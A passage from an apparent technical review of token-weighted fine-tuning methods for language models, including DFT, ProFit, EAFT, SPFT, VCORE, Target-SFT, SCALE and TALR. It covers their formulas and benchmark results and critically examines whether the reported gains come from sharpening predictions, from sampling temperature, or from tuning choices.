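A selective loss did about as well as DFT in mathematics. Li and colleagues kept ordinary cross-entropy but dropped every token with a probability below 0.2. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 38.2% with this loss and 36.5% with DFT, and the other three models scored within a percentage point of their DFT results. The advantage over SFT therefore doesn't depend on DFT's particular weights for the likelier tokens.

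As one part of a larger method, Gan and colleagues multiplied a token's loss by its probability only when that probability was below a threshold, and left the other tokens' losses unchanged. With this change alone, the smaller Qwen model scored 2 to 4.5 points higher on three mathematics tests than it did with SFT.

Li and colleagues investigated whether the unlikely tokens that may harm fine-tuning are really errors. They used OpenBookQA, a multiple-choice test of science and common knowledge with about 5,000 training questions. They fine-tuned two models on the original labels, then again after corrupting some of them.

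| Model | Before training | Clean labels, cross-entropy | Clean labels, DFT | Noisy labels, cross-entropy | Noisy labels, DFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 81.0 | 91.0 | 86.2 | 27.2 | 85.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 82.2 | 95.0 | 93.4 | 27.0 | 91.6 |

Cross-entropy did better than DFT with clean labels, although both models could already answer more than 80% of the questions. A strong prior evidently isn't enough to make DFT the better choice. DFT favors the model's prediction over the demonstration when the two disagree, so it should help when the model is usually the one that's right. Both a strong prior and careless demonstrations make that more likely.

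The results with noisy labels look too dramatic, though. Li and colleagues describe the corruption as small, yet both models trained with cross-entropy scored barely above the 25% they would get by guessing. If nine labels in ten are right, a model that fits them should still rank the right answer first. Either the corruption was heavier than it sounds or something else went wrong in training, so I wouldn't rely much on the size of that gap.

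### How DFT sharpens predictions

The weighting also changes the probabilities the model learns, even when every demonstration is correct. Suppose again that "the train was" continues with "late" 70% of the time and "full" 30% of the time. Training with cross-entropy brings the model's probability for "late" to 70%, focal loss with γ = 2 brings it to 58%, and DFT brings it to 100%.

Hu and colleagues prove this for an idealised kind of training. At each step, the program computes the weights from the current model and then trains until the model fits the weighted data perfectly. If $P_k$ is the true frequency of token k and $Q_k^{(n)}$ is the model's probability after n steps, then

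$$Q_k^{(n+1)} \propto P_k\,Q_k^{(n)}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad Q_k^{(n)} \propto Q_k^{(0)}\,P_k^{\,n}.$$

If the model starts with 50% for each word, the probability of "late" after three steps is

$$\frac{0.7^3}{0.7^3+0.3^3} = \frac{0.343}{0.370} \approx 93\%.$$

The first step takes the model to the true 70%, the second to 84%, the third to 93% and the fourth to 97%. A model that began with 5% for "late" would reach the same outcome more slowly, with 40% after three steps and 61% after four.

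Real training takes small steps and never fits the data perfectly in between, but it moves in the same direction. If q is the model's probability for "late", the average push on that word's logit under DFT is

$$0.7\,q(1-q) - 0.3\,(1-q)\,q \;=\; 0.4\,q(1-q).$$

This is positive for every q between 0 and 1. At the true probability of 0.7, where training with cross-entropy would stop, the upward push is still 0.084.

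The rest of the family sharpens less. For α between 0 and 1, setting the average push to zero gives

$$Q_k \propto P_k^{\,1/(1-\alpha)}.$$

With α = 0.5, "late" settles at 84%, the same share a perfectly calibrated model would produce when sampled at a temperature of 1 − α. A temperature of T raises every probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1, so temperatures below 1 favour the more likely tokens. As the temperature approaches 0, sampling approaches greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token. DFT has α = 1, so its ideal endpoint is a model that, when sampled at a temperature of 1, behaves as an SFT model would under greedy decoding.

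The equivalence holds only where the data contain several continuations of the same context, or of contexts that the model treats alike. Exact contexts rarely repeat in long solutions, but many similar ones occur where one writer uses "so" and another uses "thus".

Measurements fit the theory. Hu and colleagues found that average predictive entropy fell sharply during training with DFT but stayed fairly high with SFT. Wu and colleagues compared token probabilities on the training data before and after fine-tuning, and found that SFT mostly raised the low ones, while DFT increased the number of tokens with very high or very low probabilities. The tokens with the lowest probabilities after DFT were mainly words and punctuation such as "the", "let" and the comma.

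Wu and colleagues take this as a sign that fine-tuning can safely give less weight to tokens that serve only grammar. But DFT weights tokens only by the probability the model assigns them, regardless of their grammatical role. It gives less weight to the less common choice wherever writers vary, as they often do in placing commas, and it would do the same to a rarer but valid method of proof.

### Does random sampling favour a sharper model?

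At a temperature of 1.0, a model samples unlikely tokens as often as its probabilities imply, and the chance that at least one of them ruins the solution grows with the solution's length. If each of 300 tokens has a 0.5% chance of ruining the solution, the model avoids such an error 22% of the time. If sharper predictions cut the risk to 0.1% per token, it does so 74% of the time, without having learned any mathematics. A developer could get much of the same benefit from the SFT model by lowering the temperature.

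The size of this effect matters because DFT's best results come from tests at a temperature of 1.0. Hu and colleagues ran the same five benchmarks at a temperature of 0.7 and sampled only from the most likely tokens that together held 80% of the probability. The table compares the two sets of results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Wu and colleagues, temperature 1.0 | Hu and colleagues, temperature 0.7 with restriction |
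|---|---|---|
| Before training | 21.3 | 33.7 |
| SFT | 23.6 | 33.9 |
| DFT | 37.2 | 35.9 |
| DFT's lead over SFT | 13.5 | 2.1 |

The last row isn't a clean comparison, because Hu and colleagues also trained on a tenth as many examples, with smaller batches and a lower learning rate. But the first row involves no training, and the same model still scored 12 points higher under the second set of test conditions. That is nearly as much as DFT gained over the untrained model under the first set. The two groups used different test formats, so the prompts may account for some of the 12 points.

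Three other results, all from tests at a temperature of 1.0, also point to sharpening. In Wu and colleagues' main experiment, DFT beat the best score SFT ever reached within 10 to 20 training steps, while the learning rate was still rising to its full value. One pass through the data takes about 390 steps. The model had very little time to learn mathematics by then, but its existing predictions may have had time to become more decisive.

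In another experiment, Wu and colleagues trained the smaller Qwen model on about 140,000 of its own solutions, after a program had removed those with wrong answers. The model scored 24.0% with standard SFT and 35.4% with DFT, compared with 32.0% for GRPO, a reinforcement learning method. Careless demonstrations are a poor explanation for the gap between SFT and DFT, because the model wrote the solutions itself and their answers were correct. The solutions were sampled at a temperature of 1.0, so they included unlikely choices that SFT trained the model to keep making and DFT trained it to stop making.

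Li and colleagues got the oddest result when they trained the smaller Qwen model on selected portions of the tokens. With all three losses they tested, the model scored best when trained on only the 10% of tokens to which it had given the highest probabilities before training. More than 80% of the training tokens already had probabilities above 0.55, so the probabilities of the top tenth were almost certainly very close to 1. Training on tokens that the model already predicts almost perfectly can hardly teach it new mathematics, but it can make the model more confident.

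Temperature also complicates the comparison between domains. Li and colleagues sampled at 1.0 in mathematics and used greedy decoding for medicine and the puzzles, so the temperature changed along with the strength of the prior. This might explain part of the difference between mathematics, where DFT won easily, and medicine, where it made no clear difference, but it can't explain why DFT scored zero on the puzzles. Their theorem shows that, under strong simplifying assumptions, 1 − p beats cross-entropy at the first instant of training when the prior is strong. But the theorem also in effect tests at a temperature of 1.0, because it defines success as the chance that a randomly sampled token is correct.

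Some evidence suggests that sharpening doesn't fully explain the gains from these methods. Hu and colleagues used greedy decoding for their code tests, in which Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B scored 52.1% before training and 49.0% after SFT. They didn't test DFT, but two related methods did much better than SFT. One sets weights from the current model's predictions and scored 59.0%, and the other uses a frozen copy's probabilities and scored 58.0%. Greedy decoding involves no random sampling, so sampling can't account for these gaps of nine and ten points. Part of each gap comes from avoiding the drop that SFT caused, which is still a real benefit.

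Scoring the same SFT and DFT models at several temperatures, including zero, would answer most of the question and cost little, because it requires no new training.

### Learning rates and other models

A poor learning rate for SFT could also explain the gap, and both groups address this. Wu and colleagues trained the smaller Qwen model at four learning rates from 0.00001 to 0.0002, and DFT beat SFT at every one. Both methods did best at the two middle rates, which include the one used in the main experiment. Varying the batch size from 32 to 256 made little difference to either method.

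Li and colleagues tried eight learning rates with one model in each domain and report no notable changes between 0.000001 and 0.0005. This doesn't quite agree with Wu and colleagues, who saw a noticeable drop at 0.00001. Together, the two results still make it unlikely that a badly chosen learning rate explains the whole gap on the Qwen mathematics models. They don't settle the separate question of temperature.

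The learning rate does affect another of Li and colleagues' claims, that stronger models benefit more from DFT. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models of three sizes on 140,000 general instructions and had a judge compare the responses. After an adjustment for length, the DFT model won 41.0% of the comparisons at 3 billion parameters, 49.6% at 7 billion and 57.5% at 14 billion. They present this as a test in which only model size changes, but the learning rate also fell from 0.00005 for the smallest model to 0.000001 for the largest, and the batch size fell from 8 to 2. The trend may be real, but the experiment can't separate the effect of model size from the effects of those changes. A similar trend in mathematics, with models of up to 32 billion parameters, also involved lower learning rates for the larger models.

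Results from other model families are mixed. Gan and colleagues used DFT as a baseline for their own method, again with 100,000 examples from NuminaMath-CoT. These are averages of the individual scores they report on six mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | Before training | SFT | DFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 28.5 | 46.8 | 49.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 48.3 | 53.6 | 56.8 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B-Instruct | 36.6 | 40.0 | 40.8 |
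| LLaMA-3.2-3B-Instruct | 36.0 | 34.4 | 32.4 |

In these tests, DFT beats SFT by about 3 points on the Qwen models. On AMC23, a contest both groups used, the 7-billion-parameter model, before fine-tuning, scored 42.7% here and 28.0% in the tests by Wu and colleagues, so the conditions must have differed in some way that affected the scores.

On the LLaMA model, DFT scored below both SFT and the untrained model on five of the six benchmarks. This model and the DeepSeek one had already gone through instruction tuning, unlike the versions that Wu and colleagues used. Such training usually makes a model's predictions sharper, so DFT may have had less left to improve. (Researchers also have little incentive to get the best out of a rival method.)

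Qwen3-8B-Base, a newer general model, falls in between. In Hu and colleagues' tests at the lower temperature, it averaged 36.4% with SFT and 42.1% with DFT, but it had scored 42.7% before any fine-tuning.

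## How can a method tell new knowledge from a mistake in the data?

DFT gives an unlikely token little weight, whatever the reason it is unlikely. Suppose three tokens in a fine-tuning dataset each have a probability of 0.05. One is the year "1453", which the model has never learned. Another is "thus", in a place where the model would normally write "so". The last is "1463", a misprint of a year that the model already predicts correctly. A good method would teach the model the missing year, give little weight to "thus" and skip the misprint. All three tokens have the same probability, so the method needs other information to distinguish them.

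ProFit (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) does not distinguish new knowledge from mistakes in the data. It excludes tokens from the loss when their probability is below a threshold, on the theory that such tokens are mostly replaceable wording. With any threshold above 0.05, it drops both the missing year and the misprint.

### Unsure, or sure of something else?

Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning (EAFT, 2026) uses predictive entropy. If the model is unsure, an unlikely token may be worth learning. If the model is confident of something else, the token conflicts with what the model already believes, and EAFT reduces its influence. The weight is

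$$w_t = \frac{H_t^{\text{top-20}}}{\log 20}$$

where the numerator is the entropy over the model's 20 most likely next tokens. The weight is 1 if all 20 are equally likely and 0 if the model is certain. (MiLe Loss also uses entropy, but its weights start at 1, so it never switches a token off.)

If the model spreads its probability evenly over 20 years, "1453" has a probability of 0.05 and a weight of 1. Suppose the model instead gives "1463" a probability of 0.90, keeps "1453" at 0.05, and spreads the remaining 0.05 over 18 other tokens. The weight of "1453" then falls to 0.18, although its probability hasn't changed. If the model gave "1463" a probability of 0.999, the weight would be about 0.004.

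As with MiLe Loss, the entropy is the same whether the text or the model has the year wrong, so EAFT corrects a model least when it is confidently wrong. Repetition would help, because each small update towards "1453" raises the entropy and therefore the token's weight the next time the fact appears, but a fact that appears only once gets a single small update.

EAFT also gives arbitrary choices more weight than confident mistakes. If a letter could mention any of five friends, the name has a weight of 0.54.

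IDFT, another recent method, combines the two signals. Wang and colleagues give its weight as

$$w_t = p_t^{\exp(-\phi_t)}, \qquad \phi_t = \log p_t + H_t.$$

When the model spreads its probability evenly over 20 possible years, φ is 0 and "1453" has a weight of 0.05, the same as under DFT. When the model gives "1463" a probability of 90%, φ is about −2.5 and the weight of "1453" is below 10⁻¹⁵. IDFT therefore prevents training from correcting almost any mistake to which the model gives a high probability.

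Li, He and colleagues compared EAFT, ProFit and DFT under matched conditions. They trained LoRA adapters for one pass over 100,000 solutions from NuminaMath-CoT. They then sampled 16 answers to each problem in the five mathematics benchmarks that Wu and colleagues used. The table shows average accuracy in percent.

| Training | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen3-4B-Base |
|---|---|---|---|
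| None | 10.2 | 10.0 | 22.0 |
| Standard SFT | 15.5 | 21.9 | 20.0 |
| EAFT | 14.4 | 22.7 | 19.8 |
| ProFit | 26.9 | 34.4 | 32.7 |
| DFT | 32.8 | 37.5 | 34.7 |

EAFT did about as well as standard SFT, while ProFit and DFT, which use only the token's probability, gained 11 to 17 points. This fits the idea that sharpening produces much of the gain in mathematics, because ProFit and DFT favour likelier tokens and EAFT's entropy weight doesn't.

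These results aren't quite a fair test of EAFT, whose main aim is to reduce forgetting. They also don't carry over to programming. On three coding tests, Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 45.7% with standard SFT, 44.2% with ProFit, 42.1% with EAFT and 40.0% with DFT. With the two mathematics models, the four methods scored within about 3 points of each other on code.

### Which tokens become easier to predict?

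Token Cleaning (2025) applies excess loss, the score from RHO-1, to the response tokens in fine-tuning data. If the base model gives "1453" a probability of 0.05 and the reference model gives it 0.60, the score is ln(0.60/0.05), or about 2.5. If the base model also gives a misprint of that year 0.05 but the reference model gives it 0.01, the misprint scores about −1.6. The method can separate the two tokens if the reference model has learned the correct year. According to *ssToken*, work on Token Cleaning found that the reference model's quality strongly affects the results.

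ssToken does without a reference model. It compares the model in training with an earlier version of itself, such as the base model:

$$\mathrm{REL}_t = \log\frac{p_t}{p_t^{\text{old}}}$$

This "retrospective excess loss" is high for tokens that have become easier to predict since training began. If the probability of "1453" has risen from 0.05 to 0.20, its score is 1.39. If the probability of the misprint has fallen from 0.05 to 0.04, its score is −0.22.

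During a single pass, the model scores each token before training on it, so the token can only have become easier through what the model learned from other examples. A fact that several examples mention will score well, but so will an error that several examples repeat. A fact that appears only once may get no credit. The score measures whether the rest of the data supports a token, which is a reasonable substitute for accuracy only if errors are scattered rather than repeated.

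At the start of training, the old and current models are identical, so every score is zero. ssToken therefore adds a second score based on attention, which a model uses to draw on earlier tokens. For each response token, this score is the share of attention that falls on the prompt in one of the deeper layers, averaged over that layer's attention heads. ssToken rescales the first score to between 0 and 1 within each response, weights the two scores equally, and trains on a fixed share of the highest-scoring tokens. The attention score may help find tokens that are relevant to the question, but relevance does not distinguish a correct year from a misprinted one.

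The largest reported gains are 4.3% over training on every token and 2.8% over earlier selection methods, on models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Each of the two scores also beat training on every token when used alone.

### A frozen copy of the model

DFT's weights change as the model changes. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B with DFT on 10,000 medical exam questions and tracked its predictions on 64 held-out examples. Early in training, the correlation between its token probabilities and the original model's dropped to about 0.8. They also sorted the tokens into five groups by initial rank. Probabilities in the groups that started highest were soon close to 1, while those in the lowest group fell towards 0. A missing fact would normally start in the lowest group, so DFT might make it even less likely.

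The PriFT-prob method fixes each token's weight at the probability that the original model gave it, so the weight of "1453" stays at 0.05 throughout training. That weight is small, but it can't shrink to zero as the model becomes more confident of other tokens.

The frozen copy has to come from before fine-tuning. When Wang and colleagues used a copy that had already trained on 2,000 examples with DFT, the results were clearly worse. With copies from later in training, the results eventually became worse than when the token weights came from the current model.

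Another experiment with the same kind of medical questions trained LLaMA-2-7B on only half of the tokens, chosen by probability or entropy. The table shows average accuracy on three medical tests. The model scored 31.4% before training and 33.4% after standard SFT.

| Tokens in the loss | Chosen by the current model | Chosen by the frozen model |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely half | 27.3 | 30.6 |
| Least likely half | 33.8 | 35.7 |
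| Half with the highest entropy | 31.0 | 33.9 |
| Half with the lowest entropy | 24.3 | 27.4 |

Selecting tokens with the frozen model worked better in every row. But training on the less likely half of the tokens also helped far more than training on the likelier half, which is the opposite of what ProFit assumes. In medicine, many of the tokens to which the model gave low probability seem to have been worth learning.

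PriFT-prob, which favours likely tokens, scored 35.8% in the same experiment, almost the same as training on only the least likely half. The two rules treat likely tokens in opposite ways, but this has little effect because tokens that the model already predicts well contribute little gradient under either rule. The main difference is in the very unlikely tokens, which PriFT-prob nearly ignores and the other rule keeps at full strength. The similar scores suggest that those tokens did about as much harm as good here, though differences this small could also be noise.

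PriFT-prob can't distinguish the missing year from the misprint, since both start at a probability of 0.05. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it may suppress useful updates when the training data covers a subject the model knows little about. They propose a second version, PriFT-mass, which selects tokens by cumulative probability mass instead of raw probability. This is meant to keep tokens that rank well among many plausible alternatives. A year tied for first place with 19 others would presumably count as well supported, but a year far behind another with 90% probability might not. In that case, PriFT-mass would have much the same trouble with confident mistakes as EAFT.

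### A frozen copy that has seen the answer

Self-Privileged Fine-Tuning (SPFT), the method of Hu and colleagues, also takes its weights from a frozen copy of the model, but it includes the correct answer in the copy's prompt. The model in training sees only the ordinary question. If x is the question, c the correct answer and $F$ the frozen model's probability, the weight of token $y_t$ is

$$q_t = F(y_t\mid x,c,y_{<t}) \;=\; F(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\;\frac{F(c\mid x,y_{\le t})}{F(c\mid x,y_{<t})}.$$

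The second form follows from Bayes' rule. The first factor is the weight that PriFT-prob would use. The fraction measures how much the token changes the probability of the correct answer, and it is above 1 when the token makes that answer more likely.

The bakery problem from earlier shows the effect. The answer is 142, and the first step is 12 × 15 = 180. Suppose the frozen model is bad at multiplication and gives "180" and the wrong result "170" a probability of 0.05 each. Suppose too that it gives the answer 142 a probability of 0.9 after "180" and 0.1 after any other number. Before the step, the probability of 142 is 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.14. The weights are then

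$$q(180)=0.05\times\frac{0.9}{0.14}\approx 0.32, \qquad q(170)=0.05\times\frac{0.1}{0.14}\approx 0.036.$$

DFT and PriFT-prob would start both tokens at 0.05, whereas SPFT gives the right step nine times the weight of the wrong one.

The Bayesian formula describes an ideal model. SPFT adds the answer to the prompt and reads the token probabilities, without computing the probability of the answer after each step. A real language model may give inconsistent probabilities when the same information appears in a different order, so the actual weights can differ from those the formula implies. If the frozen model fails to link a step to the answer, the fraction stays near 1 and SPFT behaves like PriFT-prob.

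SPFT also relies on the answer being correct. If the dataset gives the wrong answer, steps that lead to it get extra weight. The method has nothing to check the answer against, and the frozen model can copy it from the prompt. If the whole answer is a year, the correct year and a misprint would both get a high weight.

The table gives average accuracy in Hu and colleagues' mathematical tests, which used the same training data for every method and a sampling temperature of 0.7. SPFT-SR is a variant that subtracts the average weight in each response and sets negative results to zero.

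| Training | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen3-8B-Base |
|---|---|---|
| DFT | 35.9 | 42.1 |
| PriFT-prob | 38.7 | 48.6 |
| SPFT | 42.7 | 47.8 |
| SPFT-SR | 42.3 | 49.7 |

The gap between PriFT-prob and SPFT shows the effect of giving the frozen model the answer, which raised the score by 4 points on the first model and lowered it by almost a point on the second. SPFT-SR did best on Qwen3-8B-Base, even though it should be worse at teaching surprising steps. If the average weight in a response were 0.8, SPFT-SR would drop the correct "180", whose weight of 0.32 is well below that average. Its success therefore can't come from keeping correct but surprising tokens like this one.

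Programming problems have no short answer to show the frozen model, so Hu and colleagues wrote a program that extracts an outline of each solution, such as its general algorithm and data structures. With this hint, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B averaged 59.7% on four tests, compared with 58.0% for PriFT-prob. Showing the frozen model the full solution gave 57.7%, and showing it the unit tests gave 56.5%, both slightly worse than no hint. One explanation is that the full code makes every token easy to predict, including boilerplate, so the weights are less useful for identifying which tokens matter. These differences amount to a few problems on each test.

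Hu and colleagues also tried updating the model that sees the answer, rather than keeping it frozen during training. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 29.8% with the updates and 32.9% without them.

### Does learning the token help with other text?

Gong, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *VCORE*, use the gradient instead of a second model's opinion. If $\mathcal{L}$ is the overall loss and $\ell_t$ is the loss on one token, the token's utility is

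$$s_t = \nabla\mathcal{L}\cdot\nabla\ell_t.$$

When this product is positive, a small step that improves the prediction of the token also lowers the overall loss. VCORE turns the utilities into weights that add up to 1 within each response:

$$q_t = \frac{e^{\tau s_t}}{\sum_j e^{\tau s_j}}$$

A higher τ concentrates the weight on fewer tokens. Among all weightings within a given distance of equal weights, this one gives the largest expected drop in overall loss from one small step.

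Computing a separate gradient for every token would take too long. VCORE avoids this by drawing a second batch of examples, taking a tiny trial step on it, and measuring how much the loss of each token in the first batch falls. Dividing that fall by the step size gives an estimate of the token's utility. This works because the product above is symmetrical, so if training on a token would help the model predict other text, training on that text also helps it predict the token. RHO-LOSS relies on a similar symmetry.

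Suppose the trial batch contains other multiplications, and τs is 1 for the correct "180" and −1 for the incorrect "170". The correct step then gets e², or about 7.4, times the weight of the wrong one. An isolated year is harder to check, because if nothing else in the batch relates to the siege, τs is about 0 for both "1453" and its misprint, and VCORE gives them about the same weight. An error repeated throughout the dataset could even get a high τs, because learning it in one place would help predict it in others.

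Large weights on a few tokens can make training unstable, so VCORE also rescales each update to keep its variance close to that of ordinary training. The trial step adds a full forward and backward pass, plus another forward pass to rescore the tokens. VCORE therefore needs about 2.3 times as much computation per step as standard SFT.

Gong and colleagues trained models on long reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1, using separate runs for mathematics and programming. The table shows average accuracy on two tests in each subject. In one control, they trained on a random 20% of the tokens.

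| Model | None | SFT | Random 20% | DFT | VCORE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct | 8.0 | 9.3 | 8.4 | 5.5 | 11.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 31.0 | 33.8 | 31.5 | 32.5 | 36.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 33.2 | 35.7 | 33.7 | 35.6 | 35.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 35.3 | 36.0 | 36.9 | 39.8 | 41.3 |

VCORE beat the random control on every model, by 2 to 5 points, so its choice of tokens seems to matter. Its lead over SFT ranged from almost nothing to about 5 points. Some individual differences were tiny. On the 60-problem AIME contest, for example, Qwen3-4B solved one more problem with VCORE than with SFT.

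Gong and colleagues used greedy decoding, so DFT could not benefit from random sampling. It scored below SFT on three of the four models and clearly above it on the largest. This is consistent with the suspicion that sampling accounts for part of DFT's lead in earlier experiments, although those experiments also used different training data and models.

VCORE also led on Qwen3-4B at two other learning rates and two other batch sizes. At the higher learning rate, VCORE scored 41.9% on a wider set of mathematical and scientific tests, compared with 39.1% for SFT and 38.1% for DFT. However, the team tuned two VCORE settings for each model, and DFT has no comparable settings to tune.

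These experiments provide little evidence about mistakes in data, because an automatic filter had already removed incorrect solutions. Gong and colleagues also warn that VCORE could overemphasise tokens that reveal the final answer. Such tokens might appear useful based on their gradients, even if training on them doesn't teach the model how to solve the problem.

### Supplying alternatives

Target-SFT, the method of Xie and colleagues, uses a teacher model to suggest alternatives to a doubtful token. If Q is the current model's distribution, R is the teacher's and $e_y$ puts all the probability on the observed token, the target is

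$$T = p\,e_y + (1-p)\,G, \qquad G_k \propto Q_k^{\,1-\eta}\,R_k^{\,\eta},$$

where p is the current model's probability for the observed token. The setting η controls the teacher's influence. With η = 0, the method gives the same update as DFT.

Suppose the training text says "1453", which is the correct year. The model gives "1453" a probability of 0.05, "1463" 0.90 and "1452" 0.05. The teacher gives "1453" 0.90 and each of the others 0.05. With η = 0.5, the target for "1453" is about 0.47, so the push on its logit is 0.42, compared with 0.05 under DFT.

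In the reverse case, the model and the teacher both favour "1453" and the text has the misprint "1463". The push on the misprint is then only 0.05. Target-SFT corrects the model in the first case and trains it only weakly on the misprint in the second because the teacher favours the correct year in both. If the teacher had favoured the wrong year in the first case, as the model did, the push on the correct year would also have been only 0.05.

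That could easily happen with the teachers in the experiments. Most were instruction-tuned versions of the models in training, with the same number of parameters and much the same pretraining. Their reasoning or writing may be better, but they probably share many of the same factual errors. Developers who already have such a teacher might also not need to train the weaker version.

The table shows some of the results. Each is the average accuracy over 16 answers per question, sampled at a temperature of 1.0. Distillation trains the model on a fixed mixture of the observed token and the teacher's predictions.

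| Subject and model | None | SFT | DFT | Distillation | Target-SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 14.9 | 16.7 | 32.9 | 30.8 | 38.1 |
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 15.8 | 23.9 | 37.3 | 25.8 | 39.5 |
| Medicine, LLaMA-3.1-8B | 22.6 | 47.4 | 38.6 | 41.9 | 47.7 |
| Medicine, Qwen2.5-7B | 48.5 | 40.4 | 47.4 | 50.2 | 52.7 |

On medical questions, LLaMA-3.1-8B scored 9 points lower with DFT than with SFT. DFT gives unlikely tokens less weight, which should do the most harm when a model starts with a low score and has a lot to learn, as this one did. Target-SFT made up the difference but finished only 0.3 points ahead of SFT. With Qwen2.5-7B, which already did well before training, SFT lowered the score by 8 points and Target-SFT raised it by 4.

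Target-SFT had the highest average in all ten combinations of model and dataset that Xie and colleagues tested. One of those wins is weak evidence, because they tested Target-SFT and distillation at a temperature of 0.7 and the other methods at 1.0. On one model, the three values of η they tried gave scores from 34.3% to 38.1%, all higher than the other methods' scores.

Another test replaced the weight 1 − p on the teacher-guided part with a constant. On a different set of mathematical solutions, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 41.2% with the full method, 39.1% with a constant of 0.5 and 39.0% with DFT. Constants of 0.2 and 1 did much worse. Adjusting the mixture to each token's probability improved the score by about 2 points over the constant of 0.5.

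### Reversing an update

Non-negative weights can't reverse a token's direct effect on the model, which Li, He and colleagues see as a basic limit. This limit matters little for a misprint, because if a method could identify the misprint, a weight of 0 would keep it from directly teaching the wrong year. Reversal is useful when a model has already learned something harmful, or when a method can't identify the bad tokens in advance.

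Their method, SCALE, starts with ordinary SFT using LoRA. It then freezes the model and the learned changes, and trains a small gate in each part of the network to control how strongly those changes apply. If h is the input to one part, W its original weights and ΔW the learned change, the output is

$$Wh + \lambda\,\Delta W h.$$

The gate computes λ separately for each token. A value of 1 leaves the SFT update unchanged, 0 removes it, a negative value reverses it, and a value above 1 strengthens it.

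SCALE trains the gates to minimise predictive entropy on the training responses, without using the demonstrated next tokens as labels. The reasoning is that useful parts of the update make the model more certain and harmful parts make it less certain. In a simple case with one right and one wrong answer, let p be the probability of the right answer, m its lead in logits, and a the amount that one part of the update adds to that lead. Then

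$$\frac{\partial H}{\partial\lambda} = -m\,p(1-p)\,a.$$

Suppose a is 1, so this part of the update is helpful. If the model gives the right year a probability of 0.7, m is 0.85 and the derivative is −0.18. Increasing λ lowers the entropy, so SCALE strengthens the helpful part. If the model gives the right year a probability of only 0.3, m is −0.85 and the derivative is +0.18. SCALE then weakens or reverses a part of the update that was correcting the model. SCALE therefore has the same weakness as EAFT, and could do more damage, because it actively reinforces whichever answer the model already prefers.

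In the same mathematical tests as EAFT and ProFit, SCALE scored 37.8%, 43.6% and 36.6% on the three models, which was 5.0, 6.1 and 1.9 points higher than DFT. But for each model, Li, He and colleagues tried 42 ranges for λ and reported the one that scored best on the test benchmarks.

Over three training runs on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with the winning range, SCALE averaged 37.8%, compared with 32.3% for DFT. Repeating the runs doesn't remove the advantage of having chosen the range on the same tests. But the 5.5-point gap is probably too large to come from that choice alone, since SCALE's scores varied by only about 0.2 points between runs. SCALE's 1.9-point lead on Qwen3-4B-Base is easier to doubt.

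When Li, He and colleagues trained the gates with cross-entropy instead of entropy, the smallest model scored only 16.2%, about the same as after more LoRA training. Almost all of the gain therefore depends on making the model more certain. Without a comparison with the original SFT model at a lower sampling temperature, the result is weak evidence that SCALE finds and removes harmful knowledge.

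Reversal matters to the trained gates in mathematics. On Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, about 39% of the gate values were negative, and setting those to zero cut accuracy from 37.1% to 20.1%. But the gates had adapted to one another during training, so changing some of them afterwards might do harm even if a model trained without reversal would do well. On HumanEval, a programming test, removing reversal from one set of gates for Qwen2.5-Math-7B raised the score from 49.8% to 52.6%.

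## What happens to retained skills, diversity, calibration and safety?

A model that gets better at mathematics in fine-tuning may also get worse at following instructions, or start to give the same wrong answer every time. Its mathematics scores won't show either change. Researchers have measured these side effects of token weighting in a few experiments, and one team used selective loss to stop a model from learning a subject.

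### Forgetting and the learning rate

Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Doesn’t Always Hurt General Capabilities*, designed a weighting method to reduce forgetting, called Token-Adaptive Loss Reweighting (TALR). They wanted weights that favour easy tokens without concentrating on only a few of them. If $\ell_t$ is the loss on token t, they look for weights that add up to 1 and minimise

$$\sum_t w_t\,\ell_t + \tau\sum_t w_t\log w_t.$$

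The first term favours tokens with a low loss, and the second spreads the weight out, more so when τ is large. The solution is proportional to $e^{-\ell_t/\tau}$, which equals $p_t^{1/\tau}$. In training they skip the rescaling and add a floor:

$$w_t = \max\left(p_t^{1/\tau},\, w_{\min}\right)$$

At each step, the program computes each response's average loss in the batch and sets τ to the median of these averages. *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which uses TALR as a baseline, sets the floor at 0.01.

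Apart from the floor, TALR with τ = 1 is the same as DFT. If the token "1453" has a probability of 0.05, its weight is 0.22 when τ is 2, 0.05 when τ is 1, and 0.01 (the floor) when τ is 0.5. In Lin, Wang and colleagues' experiments, τ fell as the model improved, so a token whose probability stayed at 0.05 would have lost weight over time.

The reason for targeting unlikely tokens is a theorem that limits how much a model can forget. For a fixed improvement in the new subject, the upper limit on the loss of general ability falls when training takes smaller steps, and it depends mostly on the size of the updates from unlikely tokens. A second theorem puts the largest safe step in proportion to $1/\sqrt{s}$, where s is the number of unlikely tokens per example, so four times as many unlikely tokens would halve the safe step. These are limits under simplifying assumptions, so they don't predict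 how much a real model will forget.

The main test used MedCalc, a set of about 10,000 worked medical calculations, such as scoring a patient's risk from a short note. The team fine-tuned three models with 3 or 4 billion parameters at two learning rates. They measured general ability as the average score on tests of instruction following, school mathematics and programming. FLOW weights whole examples instead of tokens, and model averaging blends the parameters from before and after fine-tuning. The figures are averages over the three models, in percent.

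| Method | Medical, low rate | General, low rate | Medical, high rate | General, high rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard SFT | 53.4 | 69.2 | 55.8 | 38.1 |
| TALR | 50.1 | 71.7 | 54.2 | 50.2 |
| FLOW | 46.9 | 69.2 | 55.3 | 45.0 |
| Model averaging | 19.8 | 72.7 | 40.1 | 64.4 |

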